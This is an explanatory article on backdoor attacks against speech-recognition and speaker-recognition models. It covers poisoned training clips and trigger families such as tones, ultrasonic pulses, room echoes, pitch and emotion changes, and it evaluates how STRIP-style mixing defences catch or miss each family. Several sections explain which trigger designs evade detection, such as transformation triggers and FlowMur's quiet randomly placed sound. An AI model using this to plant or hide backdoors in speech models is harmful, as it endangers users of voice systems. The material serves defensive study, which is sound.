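# How the design of an audio trigger decides whether backdoor defences catch it

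## Audio backdoors, the families of trigger, and how defences are scored

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular feature, the trigger, which makes it give an output the attacker chose in advance. In audio models, the trigger can be a beep, a whistle, a tone too high for people to hear, the echo of one particular room, or a change in the pitch or mood of the voice. Researchers have planted backdoors in models that recognise spoken commands, tell speakers apart or transcribe speech.

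A good speech model needs more recordings and computing power than most developers have, so they download public datasets, start from somebody else's trained model or rent a training service. Each of these gives attackers a chance to plant a backdoor. *Going in Style* (Koffas, Pajola and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Mozilla's Common Voice, a crowdsourced speech collection in which volunteers check each recording against its transcript. Anyone who contributes to such a collection can submit poisoned recordings.

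A defence may look for the poisoned recordings, repair the model, or block the trigger before it reaches it. Each approach relies on some assumption about what a trigger is like, but triggers differ greatly.

### How a few poisoned clips plant a backdoor

A small spoken-command classifier is enough to show how an audio backdoor works. In *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used Speech Commands, a public Google dataset of one-second clips in which many different people each say a single word. They kept ten of the words, which left 23,726 clips. A classifier trained on these clips gives each of the ten words a probability, and its answer is the most probable word. The attacker wants the classifier to answer "left" whenever the trigger is present, whatever word the person said.

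In this scenario the attacker can only tamper with the dataset before the victim downloads it, and doesn't know what network the victim will use or how the victim will train it. The attacker adds the trigger to one clip in a hundred and changes the label of each of those clips to "left". The clean dataset is a set of pairs (x, y), where x is a recording and y is its label. The poisoned dataset replaces a share γ of these pairs, called the poisoning rate, with pairs (G(x), "left"), where G is the operation that adds the trigger. The victim then trains the network in the normal way, adjusting its parameters θ to minimise the total loss Σ L(f_θ(x), y) over the poisoned dataset.

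The attack works because that last step is ordinary training, which teaches the network to use any pattern that predicts the labels. The poisoned clips contain different words and voices. They share only the trigger, which always comes with the label "left", so the network can lower its loss on all of them by associating the trigger with that label. On clean clips, which lack the trigger, the network still uses the sound of the word.

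A backdoor barely affects ordinary performance. Cai and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a network first designed for images, on the ten words, and it classified 95.11% of clean test clips correctly. They then retrained it under six attacks, each of which poisoned 1% of the data. Accuracy on clean clips stayed between 94.10% and 94.97%, while the network classified between 95.52% and 99.87% of triggered clips as "left". A developer who tested only on ordinary recordings would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

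Backdoor attacks can also work with less than 1% of the training data poisoned. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) mostly used 80 poisoned clips or fewer against their convolutional networks. Eighty clips made up 0.59% of the training data for a ten-word classifier and 0.21% for a thirty-word one. When the trigger lasted at least a quarter of a second, 20 clips were enough for a high success rate. A longer trigger changes more of the input, and the network learns it from fewer examples.

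A person who listens to a poisoned clip can notice the attack, because the clip says "right" but is labelled "left". Attackers can avoid this with a clean-label attack, in which they add the trigger only to clips that already say "left" and change no labels. This is less efficient, because the spoken word already predicts the label and the network relies less on the trigger. Cai and colleagues had to poison 9% of the data to make clean-label versions of their two attacks work, with average success rates of 81% and 73%. In *Going in Style*, Koffas and colleagues tried six triggers, and only two were effective without relabelling.

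Some attackers have more control and can train the model themselves, or fine-tune a finished model and pass it on, which lets them shape the trigger and the model together. This added control matters for defences mainly because a victim who receives a finished model has no poisoned dataset to inspect.

### Waveforms, sampling rates and spectrograms

Several defences depend on what a digital recording can hold. A microphone turns changing air pressure into a voltage, and the recorder measures that voltage at regular intervals. The resulting list of numbers is the waveform, and the number of measurements per second is the sampling rate. Speech Commands has a sampling rate of 16 kHz, so a one-second clip is a list of 16,000 numbers.

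Capturing a tone requires more than two measurements per cycle of the wave. This is the Nyquist rule, and it limits a recording to frequencies below half its sampling rate. Speech recognition normally uses audio sampled at 16 kHz, which holds nothing above 8 kHz. Human hearing reaches about 20 kHz, so this format leaves out more than half of the audible range. Recording a tone above 20 kHz requires a sampling rate above 40 kHz, such as the 44.1 kHz common in music.

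Most speech classifiers work on features computed from the waveform rather than on the waveform itself. *Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pipeline. Software cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds, and computes how much energy each frame has at each frequency. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical. A steady tone appears as a thin horizontal line, a click as a vertical stripe, and speech as a set of bands that bend and break over time. The software then groups the frequencies into a few dozen ranges (40 is common), spaced roughly to match human hearing. Many systems then compress each frame into a short list of numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients.

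So the classifier receives the one-second clip as a table of about a hundred frames, with forty values per frame. An attacker's trigger has to change that table, and what a defender can do depends heavily on whether the change is confined to a few cells or spread over all of them.

### Sounds added to the speech

The oldest and simplest triggers are additive. The attacker takes the speech x and lays a second sound d on top:

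y = x + d

Here d does not depend on x, so the same d is added to every recording. It may be a fixed tone, a burst of noise or a waveform that the attacker tuned by computer. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reproduced seven audio backdoors to test defences on all of them, used a plain sine tone, called SineTone, as the basic case.

An ultrasonic trigger is an additive trigger whose d lies above the range of human hearing. *Can You Hear It?* uses a 21 kHz pulse. Speech Commands clips contain no frequencies above 8 kHz, so Koffas and colleagues first had to convert them from a sampling rate of 16 kHz to 44.1 kHz. They acknowledge that this rate is not typical for speech recognition, though some public speech-to-text services accept it. They also note that the attack cannot work on a system that samples at less than about 42 kHz.

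Microphones create an exception to that limit. They do not respond in perfect proportion to the sound that reaches them, and the resulting distortion can turn an ultrasonic signal into a lower-frequency one before sampling. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), a survey, describes attacks that use this effect to send inaudible voice commands to phones and speakers. Koffas and colleagues chose not to use this effect. A low sampling rate therefore protects against a 21 kHz tone in a sound file, but less reliably against ultrasound played at a microphone.

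The word "ultrasonic" can also be misleading in this literature. The attack called Ultrasonic in *STEP* runs on speech recorded at 16 kHz, as does the ultrasonic attack that Cai and colleagues used for comparison. Unless these researchers first raised the sampling rate, the tone they tested lay below 8 kHz, where people can hear it. The word "inaudible" is used even more loosely. *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (2024) uses triggers that ordinary phones and laptops can play, and bases its claim of inaudibility on their being at least 3.54 decibels weaker than the background noise.

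An environmental trigger is an everyday sound, such as a whistle or birdsong, that a listener would assume came from the surroundings. It fits the same equation, and *STEP* includes one under the name Natural. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) applies the idea to Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. It adds the trigger sound to the start of the speech and a target phrase to the start of the transcript, to train the model to output a command such as "move forward" when the sound is present. Because the trigger and the speech do not overlap in time, this is about the easiest kind of trigger to cut out.

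An attacker has less control when the trigger is played aloud in a real room. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) requires such a trigger to survive being played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a cheap microphone, to work on speech the attacker has never heard, and to work whenever it starts in the recording. The trigger also can't simply drown out the speaker with loud music. These requirements push physical triggers towards being robust and the same for every input, a combination that some defences look for.

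### Changes made to the speech itself

Koffas and colleagues wrote *Going in Style* to describe a different sort of trigger. They ask whether a trigger can be something that the sample is, where earlier triggers were something that the sample has. A clip with a beep has a beep. A clip that somebody has shifted up in pitch contains no extra object; it is a high-pitched clip. They write the two cases as x + ε and S(x), where S is a function that takes the whole recording and returns an altered version of it. In the notation used for additive triggers above, the second case is

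y = S(x)

and this is a transformation trigger. The difference y − x still exists as a waveform, of course. But it depends on x and is different for every recording, so there is no fixed d to find and subtract.

One of their own triggers shows where the line falls. Chorus, a guitar effect, produces S(x) = x(t) + α·x(t − d), where d is here a short delay and α a volume. It has a plus sign in it and looks additive. What it adds, though, is a delayed copy of the same speech, and so by the definition it is a transformation. Their attack, JingleBack, builds six triggers out of such effects: pitch shift, distortion, chorus, reverberation and a few others. (Wang and colleagues summarise JingleBack as convolution with a music jingle, which is not how the original works, so their results for it may belong to a somewhat different trigger.)

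Stylistic triggers alter how speech sounds, including its pitch, timbre, emotion or rhythm. Raising a recording by n semitones multiplies its frequencies by 2^(n/12), so a rise of five semitones is a factor of about 1.33. Cai and colleagues used that rise in PBSM, a hybrid attack that also inserts a short high-pitched signal at the loudest moment of the clip, where the speech hides it. On ResNet-18, the pitch change alone gave an attack success rate of 85.65%, and adding the signal raised it to 95.78%. Their other attack, VSVC, changes timbre by using voice-conversion software to make every poisoned clip sound as though one chosen person had spoken it. *EmoBack* (2024) uses emotion as the trigger, so that sad speech, for example, sets off the backdoor. Another attack, RSRT, alters rhythm.

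Room acoustics belong here too, although a room is part of the environment. When somebody speaks indoors, the microphone picks up the direct sound and then hundreds of echoes, each with its own delay and strength. The list of these delays and strengths is the room impulse response, h, and what the microphone records is the speech convolved with it:

y = h ∗ x

which means that every instant of speech comes back as a trail of fainter copies. TrojanRoom, the attack in *Devil in the Room*, uses the impulse response of one chosen room as the trigger. The attacker walks in and talks, and needs no device. The obvious trouble is that everybody else in the room carries the same echo, so Chen and colleagues poison only recordings from one source class, and the backdoor then responds to the room only in combination with that class. That makes it less general than a beep that works on anything, and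 harder for defences that look for a trigger which overrides all content.

Stylistic triggers are harder to use than beeps because high voices and sad voices are common in clean speech, under every label, while beeps do not occur there. Koffas and colleagues note that a stylistic backdoor needs a trigger that is rare in the clean data, and they chose their effects accordingly. The pitch experiments of Cai and colleagues are consistent with this. With no inserted signal, raising the pitch by one semitone, which is well within the range of ordinary voices, succeeded on 33.61% of clips with ResNet-18. Raising it by seven semitones succeeded on 89.35%.

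The strong versions can also be noticeable. In a listening test for *Going in Style*, people correctly identified the word in 95% of untouched clips but only 45% of clips with the heaviest combination of effects. For the other five styles, they identified it in 71% to 89% of clips.

In the newest case, *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech models so that one named person's natural voice is the trigger. They needed as little as two minutes of that person's real recordings, supplemented with cloned speech. The backdoor then fired on 90.2% of the person's unseen clips in a medium-sized Whisper model and on 97.0% in Parakeet, a transcription model from Nvidia. Nobody alters the input, so S(x) does not apply and there is no cleaner version of the recording to recover.

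| Family | Named attack | What the trigger is |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, y = x + d | SineTone | A fixed tone laid over the speech |
| Ultrasonic, y = x + d with d above 20 kHz | The pulse in *Can You Hear It?* | A 21 kHz tone, which needs recordings sampled above 42 kHz |
| Environmental sound, y = x + d | Natural | A clip of an everyday sound |
| Room acoustics, y = h ∗ x | TrojanRoom | The echo pattern of one particular room |
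| Stylistic, pitch, y = S(x) | PBSM | Speech raised five semitones, plus a short hidden high note |
| Stylistic, rhythm, y = S(x) | RSRT | A change in the timing of the speech |
| Stylistic, timbre, y = S(x) | VSVC | Speech converted into another person's voice |
| Stylistic, emotion, y = S(x) | EmoBack | Speech given a chosen emotional tone |
| Stylistic, music effect, y = S(x) | JingleBack | Speech passed through guitar effects |

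### What a defence needs to be true of the trigger

Three properties of a trigger family matter to a defender. One is whether the trigger can be separated from the speech. *EmoBack* notes that a single tone is a spike in the frequency domain. Filtering out the spike leaves nearly all of the speech intact. A rise in pitch, by contrast, shifts every part of the voice, so a defender cannot remove it by deleting a region of the spectrogram without losing the voice as well.

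The two kinds of trigger may also differ in whether they survive mixing with other speech. Suppose a defender blends the suspicious recording with a random one, r, in proportions α and 1 − α. With an additive trigger, the blend is αx + αd + (1 − α)r. The trigger is weaker but keeps its shape, so a backdoored classifier may go on answering "left" even as the words become unintelligible. With a transformation trigger, the blend is αS(x) + (1 − α)r, and only one of the two voices has the altered style. The recording as a whole no longer has the style that the network learned, so there is less reason to expect the classifier to keep giving the same answer.

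The remaining property is whether the trigger survives ordinary acoustic distortion that a speech model should tolerate, such as some background noise, a different room, a low-pass filter or a slight change of speed. A room trigger looks fragile because adding a second room's echo to the first produces an echo that matches neither room. A loud tone in the middle of the speech range should survive most of these changes, but a low-pass filter removes a tone at 21 kHz.

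A trigger's family does not fully determine its three properties. TrojanModel, an attack on speech transcription that Wang and colleagues discuss, adds a computer-tuned noise to the speech, and basic signal processing weakens it even though it is additive. Loudness also matters. When Koffas and colleagues played their 21 kHz pulse at a phone running a backdoored classifier, it worked only in silence; once somebody spoke, the stronger speech determined the classifier's output. The same pulse worked very well in a digital file, where the attacker sets the volume. A finding that a defence catches additive triggers therefore applies to additive triggers of the strength tested.

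### Where a defence can act, and what access it needs

There are three places to intervene, and who the defender is largely settles which of them is available.

Defences can act earliest on the training data. A developer who collected or downloaded the dataset can search it for poisoned clips and discard them before training, or train a first model and look for clips that it represents unusually. A company that bought a finished model can't do this because it doesn't have the dataset.

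The next group of defences changes the model's weights. A defender can prune neurons that seem to serve only the backdoor, or continue training on clean recordings in the hope that the network stops responding to the trigger. Both methods require access to the weights and some trusted recordings. The defender doesn't have to identify which incoming recordings are attacks, because a successful repair stops all such attacks from working.

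The last place a defender can act is on the incoming audio, when the model is in use. The defender can test each recording and reject suspicious ones, or clean every recording before it reaches the model. Cleaning is called purification when it aims to disable the trigger while keeping the speech recognisable. Defenders can apply a fixed filter without access to the model, but to run a mixing or distortion test they must be able to send it many altered versions of the same recording and see the outputs.

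Some services return a probability for every label, and others return only the winning label. STRIP, the best-known mixing test, needs the probabilities, while the detector in *STEP* needs only labels but makes 26 extra queries per recording. Wang and colleagues sort defences by access into white-box (training data and model internals), gray-box (internals without the training data) and black-box (outputs only). These terms have different meanings when the literature applies them to attackers. A gray-box attacker is usually one who can poison data but can't see the training process.

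Defenders with less access generally have fewer kinds of evidence, but the defender with the most access isn't necessarily the safest. Pruning still fails, even with access to every weight, if the backdoor has no dedicated neurons.

### How to read the scores

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Benign accuracy is the share of clean recordings that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test samples for which it gives the attacker's target output, as defined in the survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Papers shorten attack success rate to ASR, which also stands for automatic speech recognition, so using the full term avoids confusion.

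A repair or purification method should lower the attack success rate without lowering benign accuracy. Both figures are needed, because a model that outputs random labels has also lost its backdoor. Even a complete repair will not necessarily bring the attack success rate to zero. If the attack's target label is "left" and the test set of a ten-word classifier includes real clips of that word, a trigger that does nothing will still score around 10%.

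Heavy transformations can cause errors even in a model with no backdoor. When Koffas and colleagues played their altered clips to such models, two of the six styles caused errors about 70% of the time. These errors don't strictly count as attack successes, because the wrong answer could be any word. But even if a defence disables the backdoor, the model may still get the word wrong because the clip itself is damaged.

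A detector, which sorts recordings into clean and triggered, needs other scores. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses the two standard ones. The false rejection rate is the share of clean recordings that the detector wrongly flags, and the false acceptance rate is the share of triggered recordings that it misses. Most detectors give each recording a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold produces more false rejections and fewer false acceptances.

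In practice, the defender can control only one of these two rates. Defenders have clean recordings but generally no examples of the attack, so they usually set the threshold to flag a chosen share of clean recordings, say 3%. The attacker's trigger then determines the false acceptance rate.

Because the result depends on the threshold, researchers also report two summary figures. The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen triggered recording a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%. A score far below 50% means that the detector usually gives the clean recording the higher suspicion score. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false rejection and false acceptance rates are equal, and lower is better. Finding that threshold requires triggered recordings, which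 the defender doesn't have, so researchers can use the equal error rate to compare detectors, but a defender can't use it to set a threshold.

None of these scores reflects how rare attacks are. Gao and colleagues report that, with the false rejection rate (the share of clean inputs flagged) set at 3%, their detector had an average false acceptance rate (the share of triggered inputs missed) of 3.55% on audio. They also note that triggered inputs would be very rare compared with legitimate ones. If one recording in 10,000 carried the trigger, a million recordings would include 100 triggered ones. At the reported rates, the detector would catch about 96 of them but also flag about 30,000 clean recordings, so only about 0.3% of its alarms would be correct.

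Of the million, 100 are triggered and 999,900 are clean. The detector catches 96.45% of the triggered ones, which is about 96. It also flags 3% of the clean ones, which is 29,997. That makes about 30,093 alarms, of which 96 are real: 0.32%, or one in 312. In general, if π is the share of recordings that carry the trigger, the share of alarms that are real is

π(1 − FAR) / [π(1 − FAR) + (1 − π)FRR]

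with FAR for the false acceptance rate and FRR for the false rejection rate.

Even a detector that missed no triggers would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.32% to 0.33%. Almost all of the alarms come from clean recordings, so the false rejection rate has to fall. For even half of the alarms to be real, it would have to be below 0.01%, about three hundred times lower than the 3% in the example. Whether 3% is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the device merely asks the speaker to repeat the command, it inconveniences about one user in 33 and stops most attacks. If a person investigates every alarm, they will check about three hundred clean recordings for each one that contains a trigger. With the same error rates, a larger share of alarms would be real where triggers are more common. In a dataset with 1% of its clips poisoned, the share would be about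 one in four.

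## Detecting triggers by mixing in other speech: STRIP and its audio versions

STRIP tests one incoming recording at a time. The defender repeatedly mixes the recording with other people's speech and checks the model's confidence in its prediction each time. For an ordinary recording, the added speech should lower that confidence. If confidence stays high whatever the defender mixes in, the prediction probably depends on something other than the words.

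In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed the test for images. They planted a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits so that it labelled images with a small square in the bottom-right corner as 7. They then blended an image of an 8 separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The classifier's prediction changed from blend to blend when the 8 had no square, but it was always 7 when the square was present.

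Attackers like triggers that work on any input because they are the easiest to use. Gao and colleagues call these triggers input-agnostic, and STRIP relies on this property. A trigger that overrides any digit should also override a blend of two digits, as long as it remains recognisable after blending. A square in the corner of an image does, since blending makes it fainter without changing its shape or position. For audio, this depends on the kind of trigger.

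### How STRIP turns the mixes into a score

The defender needs a small collection of trusted clean recordings. To test a recording x, the defender makes N copies of it and adds a different, randomly drawn clean recording to each copy, a step known as superimposition. The model then returns a probability for every label on every mix. If y_{n,i} is the probability of label i on mix n, the score is the average entropy of the N answers:

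H = (1/N) Σ_n ( −Σ_i y_{n,i} log₂ y_{n,i} )

Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread. Suppose a classifier with ten labels gives the attacker's target label a probability of 0.99 on a mix that contains the trigger, with the remaining 0.01 spread evenly over the other nine labels. The target label contributes 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.014 bits, and the other nine together contribute 0.01 × log₂(900), or about 0.098 bits, so the entropy is about 0.112 bits. If the classifier instead hears a mix of two clean recordings and gives each of the two spoken words a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 2 × 0.5 × log₂(2) = 1 bit, about nine times as high. The maximum for ten labels is about 3.32 bits, when all ten are equally probable.

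The defender flags a recording if its score is at or below a threshold. With 2,000 clean recordings and a chosen false rejection rate of 1%, the threshold is the 20th lowest of their scores.

The formula averages the uncertainty within each answer, which is slightly different from checking whether the answers agree. If the defender mixes in speech so loud that it drowns out the tested recording, the classifier will confidently recognise the louder word every time. Its answers will vary from mix to mix, but the average entropy will be close to zero, so the defender will flag a clean recording. If the added speech is too quiet, the classifier will confidently recognise the original word, and the entropy will again be low. The score can separate clean recordings from triggered ones only if the added speech is at a volume that leaves the classifier unsure about clean speech.

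The choice of recordings to mix in also matters when there are few classes. With only two classes, a randomly chosen recording often belongs to the same class as the tested input, so mixing it in hardly changes the model's output. In a text experiment on film reviews labelled positive or negative, Gao and colleagues cut the false acceptance rate from 10.3% to 2.05% by drawing only from the opposite class. A voice-verification system that either accepts or rejects a speaker would have the same problem.

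The formula also requires a fixed list of labels. Every STRIP experiment described below used a classifier that identifies either spoken commands or speakers. A transcription model outputs a sentence, so a defender would first have to decide what to compute the entropy of.

### Spoken digits with a noise trigger

In 2019, STRIP-ViTA extended STRIP from images to text and audio. Gao and colleagues trained classifiers on the ten spoken digits in Speech Commands. Their trigger was randomly generated noise that resembled background noise and lasted for the whole one-second clip. They poisoned 1,000 clips and tested a one-dimensional convolutional network and a two-dimensional one that takes a spectrogram as input. The trigger succeeded on 98.36% of clips with the one-dimensional network and 99.43% with the two-dimensional one.

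The test used 100 mixes for each clip. At a false rejection rate of 3%, the false acceptance rate was 3.55% for the one-dimensional network and 5.45% for the two-dimensional one. The lower figure, which the paper's summary presents as its average for audio, leaves out triggered clips that did not fool the classifier. With those clips included, the one-dimensional network's rate was 5.30%, so the two networks performed almost equally. The exclusion is defensible, since a trigger that fails does no harm, but it removes the clips that STRIP is least able to detect. It lowers the one-dimensional network's rate by 1.75 percentage points, which is close to the 1.64% of triggered clips on which the attack failed.

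The threshold for the one-dimensional network was only 0.066 bits, so the triggered recording in the worked example, at 0.112 bits, would have passed as clean. A recording would fall below the threshold only if the classifier gave the target label a probability of about 99.5% on a typical mix. Clips with the noise trigger usually met this condition easily. When Gao and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.019 bits to cut false rejections to 0.5%, the detector still caught about 90% of the triggered clips.

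The results were better on images. Gao and colleagues separated clean and triggered images without error on two standard datasets, even when they blended traffic signs into photographs of unrelated objects. On audio, 3% of the clean digits also scored below 0.066 bits. The classifier's predictions for these clips showed almost no uncertainty despite the added speech, so only a lower threshold would stop them being flagged, and that would let more triggered clips through.

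STRIP is fast enough to run on live audio. For the one-dimensional speech network, Gao and colleagues used ten mixes per clip, the smallest number at which the spread of clean scores stopped changing much. Testing a clip this way took 2.56 milliseconds, compared with 1.58 milliseconds for an ordinary prediction. The test is this fast because the network can process all the mixes at once.

They also tried noise triggers lasting between 0.3 seconds and the full second, which remained detectable. The detector missed fewer clips when the attack was more successful. When they planted two half-second triggers with different target labels in the same model, the false acceptance rates were 3.65% and 2.45% at the same 3% setting. From these results, they concluded that STRIP would work against any variant of the attack, provided that the trigger is input-agnostic and the attacker wants a high attack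 success rate. They argued that an attacker could evade detection by weakening the trigger, but would then lose much of the benefit of the backdoor. However, all of their audio triggers were noises added to the speech.

### Mixing at a fixed strength

Plain superimposition ignores how loud the two recordings are. A quiet clip may disappear under the added speech, while a loud one hardly changes. Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, a paper first accepted for a 2024 conference, correct for this with a version they call S-STRIP. They set the signal-to-noise ratio in advance, treating the tested recording x as the signal and the added recording p as the noise. The mix is

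x_p = x + αp, with α = √( Σx² / (10^(q/10) Σp²) )

where q is the chosen ratio in decibels and the sums run over all the samples in each waveform. They used 10 decibels, which gives the tested recording ten times the energy of the added one. If the two start out equally loud, α is about 0.32. If the added recording starts out with four times the energy, α falls to about 0.16, so the tested recording faces the same relative disturbance.

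Xin and Lv tested S-STRIP on ten words from Speech Commands and on AudioMNIST, a collection of spoken digits. Their classifiers were a small convolutional network and a recurrent network, which processes the sound in order and uses attention to weight different moments. They poisoned 1% of the data with one of three triggers: random noise, an environmental sound such as a whistle, or a 6 kHz tone. They call the tone ultrasonic, but 6 kHz is well within human hearing. Every backdoor had an attack success rate above 99%. The table gives the false acceptance rates at a false rejection rate of 1%.

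| Trigger | Speech Commands, convolutional | Speech Commands, recurrent | AudioMNIST, convolutional | AudioMNIST, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 2.90% | 0% | 5.85% |
| Environmental sound | 1.50% | 16.10% | 0% | 11.40% |
| 6 kHz tone | 0.70% | 9.95% | 1.5% | 7.30% |

The choice of network affected detection more than the choice of trigger. On Speech Commands, S-STRIP missed the environmental sound about ten times as often with the recurrent network as with the convolutional one. Both networks had learned the trigger almost equally well, with attack success rates of 99.52% and 99.86% on unmixed recordings, but the recurrent network's predictions were more often uncertain once a second voice was present.

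Accepting more false alarms helped in some cases. For the environmental sound on the recurrent network, raising the false rejection rate from 1% to 5% reduced the miss rate from 16.10% to 6.50% on Speech Commands, but only from 11.40% to 10.00% on AudioMNIST. The improvement on AudioMNIST was small evidently because about a tenth of the triggered digits had entropies well within the normal range for clean speech.

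S-STRIP's correction for loudness is sensible, but Xin and Lv give detection results only for their own version, so it is unclear how much the fixed ratio improves on plain STRIP. They test three triggers, which they present as the three kinds used in attacks on speech recognition. All three are additive, so the results don't cover triggers that transform the speech.

### Seven backdoors on one speaker-recognition model

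The March 2026 paper *STEP* compares how well STRIP detects additive and transformation triggers under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues trained models to recognise the 251 speakers in a 100-hour portion of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. They used an x-vector network, a standard design that condenses a recording of any length into a single vector describing the voice. They planted seven backdoors, poisoning 20% of the training data each time. The attack success rates ranged from 95.8% to 100%, so a weak backdoor can't explain a poor detection result. They ran STRIP with ten mixes per recording.

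| Attack | Kind of trigger | STRIP's AUROC | STRIP's equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Added everyday sound | 100.00% | 0.12% |
| SineTone | Added tone | 99.97% | 0.77% |
| Ultrasonic | Added high tone | 99.97% | 0.52% |
| PBSM | Raised pitch plus a short added note | 91.61% | 14.51% |
| JingleBack | Music effect | 88.42% | 18.97% |
| EmoBack | Emotional tone | 76.56% | 29.67% |
| TrojanRoom | Echo of one room | 76.23% | 30.19% |

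STRIP detected the three additive triggers almost perfectly and did worse on every transformation trigger. Among the transformations, it detected PBSM best, possibly because PBSM's added note should survive mixing as well as any other tone does.

These failures are only partial, because mixing still reveals something about the triggers. Even on TrojanRoom, STRIP gave a recording with the room's echo a more suspicious score than a clean one about three times out of four, compared with half the time for guessing.

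That is too little for a detector that must rarely raise false alarms. On TrojanRoom, the threshold that balances the two error rates flags about 30% of clean recordings and misses about 30% of triggered ones. A voice assistant that rejected three in ten of its users' commands would be impractical, so a defender would have to set the threshold much lower. We can estimate how many triggered recordings STRIP would then miss by assuming that clean and triggered scores follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, an AUROC of 76.23% implies an equal error rate of about 31%, close to the measured 30.19%. By the same estimate, a defender who flags only 3% of clean recordings would miss about 81% of triggered recordings for TrojanRoom and nearly half for PBSM, even though the AUROC for PBSM is above 90%.

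The comparison has limits. A poisoning rate of 20% is very high, and the strong backdoors it produces may be easier for STRIP to detect than those an attacker would plant with 1%. Using ten mixes instead of 100 makes each score noisier, which works against STRIP, although Gao and colleagues considered ten sufficient for their speech network. The row in the table covers one network and one task, and the results for S-STRIP suggest that the choice of network can matter a lot. All seven attacks shared the same settings, so these limits don't readily explain why the results divide so cleanly between additive triggers and transformations.

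### Why mixing dilutes a transformation

The room trigger makes the reason easy to see. Suppose that two people really did speak at once in the attacker's room. The microphone would record both voices with the room's echo:

α(h ∗ x) + (1 − α)(h ∗ r)

where h is the room's impulse response, x is the tested speech and r is the other person's speech. STRIP produces something else:

α(h ∗ x) + (1 − α)r

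The model learned to respond to recordings in which every sound has that room's echo, but the second voice in this mix lacks it. A beep doesn't have this problem, because mixing only makes it quieter.

The other transformations also leave the trigger in only one of the two voices. Some of the trigger remains, and the second speaker may sometimes pause, leaving only the altered voice audible. This would explain why STRIP does better than chance. But the model only sometimes predicts the target label with high confidence, so its average entropy often falls within the range for clean recordings.

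STRIP had already performed poorly against emotional triggers before the *STEP* comparison. *EmoBack* tested STRIP-ViTA on two speaker-identification networks, in English and Chinese, with neutral and sad speech as the triggers. Even at false rejection rates of 25% and 50%, the false acceptance rate remained high. The paper's written definitions of these two rates are the reverse of Gao and colleagues', so its individual figures need careful reading. Under either definition, reducing one kind of error to a useful level made the other unacceptably common.

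Sad speech was slightly easier to detect than neutral speech. The paper suggests that sadness remains distinctive when mixed with speech in other emotions. Most ordinary recordings are fairly neutral, so a defender who collects clean recordings independently might add the neutral trigger to clean inputs by mixing those recordings in. This would lower the entropy of the clean inputs and make the triggered ones harder to pick out.

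The EmoBack experiments also used real emotional recordings, while Wang and colleagues say their version modifies prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. STRIP performed poorly in both cases, so the result doesn't seem to depend on how the attacker produces the emotion.

Some backdoors also depend on what the person says or who is speaking, which breaks STRIP's assumption that the trigger works on any input. The original TrojanRoom backdoor, for example, needs both the room's echo and a particular source class, and mixing in a random recording obscures both. If Wang and colleagues kept this condition when they reproduced the attack, it could help explain why TrojanRoom had the lowest score of the seven. Gao and colleagues exclude such class-specific backdoors from their claims and call detecting them an open challenge.

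*Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, July 2026) combines several of these difficulties. It uses voice conversion to change the timbre of only part of an utterance, whereas the earlier VSVC attack converts all of it. It also plants several backdoors at once, pairing each attacked word with its own target word. Adding another voice would dilute the converted passage, as it does any change of timbre. If the backdoor depends on both the new timbre and the original word, the added speech would interfere with the word too. However, the attack is harder to carry out, because the attacker needs access to the recording before it reaches the model in order to convert the voice.

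### A quiet added sound that STRIP misses

STRIP does not catch every trigger that an attacker adds to the speech. It misses the one in *FlowMur* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which is very quiet and can start at any point in the recording.

In this scenario, the attacker can see only the training clips that carry the target label, so they collect other speech, train a substitute classifier, and tune a short sound until it makes the substitute choose the target label. At each tuning step, the sound starts at a new random position in the clip. The attacker then adds the sound to clips of the target word, again at random positions, without changing any labels. In the main experiments, the sound lasted half the length of a clip, and Lan and colleagues poisoned 70% of the target word's clips.

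They scaled the trigger to be 30 decibels weaker than the speech in each clip, so it had one thousandth of the energy. Its volume therefore depends on the clip, but the sound is always the same, so it still counts as additive for STRIP. In a listening test, people judged 68% of these clips to be clean, compared with 78.4% of clips without the trigger.

The attack succeeded 99.83% of the time on Speech Commands and 98.29% of the time on a set of Persian football terms. When Lan and colleagues ran STRIP, the entropies of clean and triggered recordings overlapped too much for the test to separate them. Gao and colleagues' reasoning implies that this trigger should have been easy to detect, because it works on any input and almost never fails.

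They also tested a whistle, which STRIP detected at both fixed and random positions. The whistle was a much weaker attack. On Speech Commands, it succeeded 36.17% of the time at a fixed position and 56.65% at a random one, while the trigger that STRIP missed nearly always worked. A high attack success rate on ordinary recordings shows that a trigger can override the speech it was designed to accompany, but not that it will still work after the defender adds another voice.

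Lan and colleagues offer two explanations. A trigger that can start anywhere is more likely to overlap with the speech in a clip, which distorts the trigger, and a quiet trigger is easier to disturb. But STRIP also caught their whistle at random positions, so a variable position can't be enough to defeat it. Quietness probably matters more, perhaps in combination with the changing position, although FlowMur's trigger also differs from the whistle in being tuned by computer. It would be useful to test a whistle as quiet as FlowMur's trigger.

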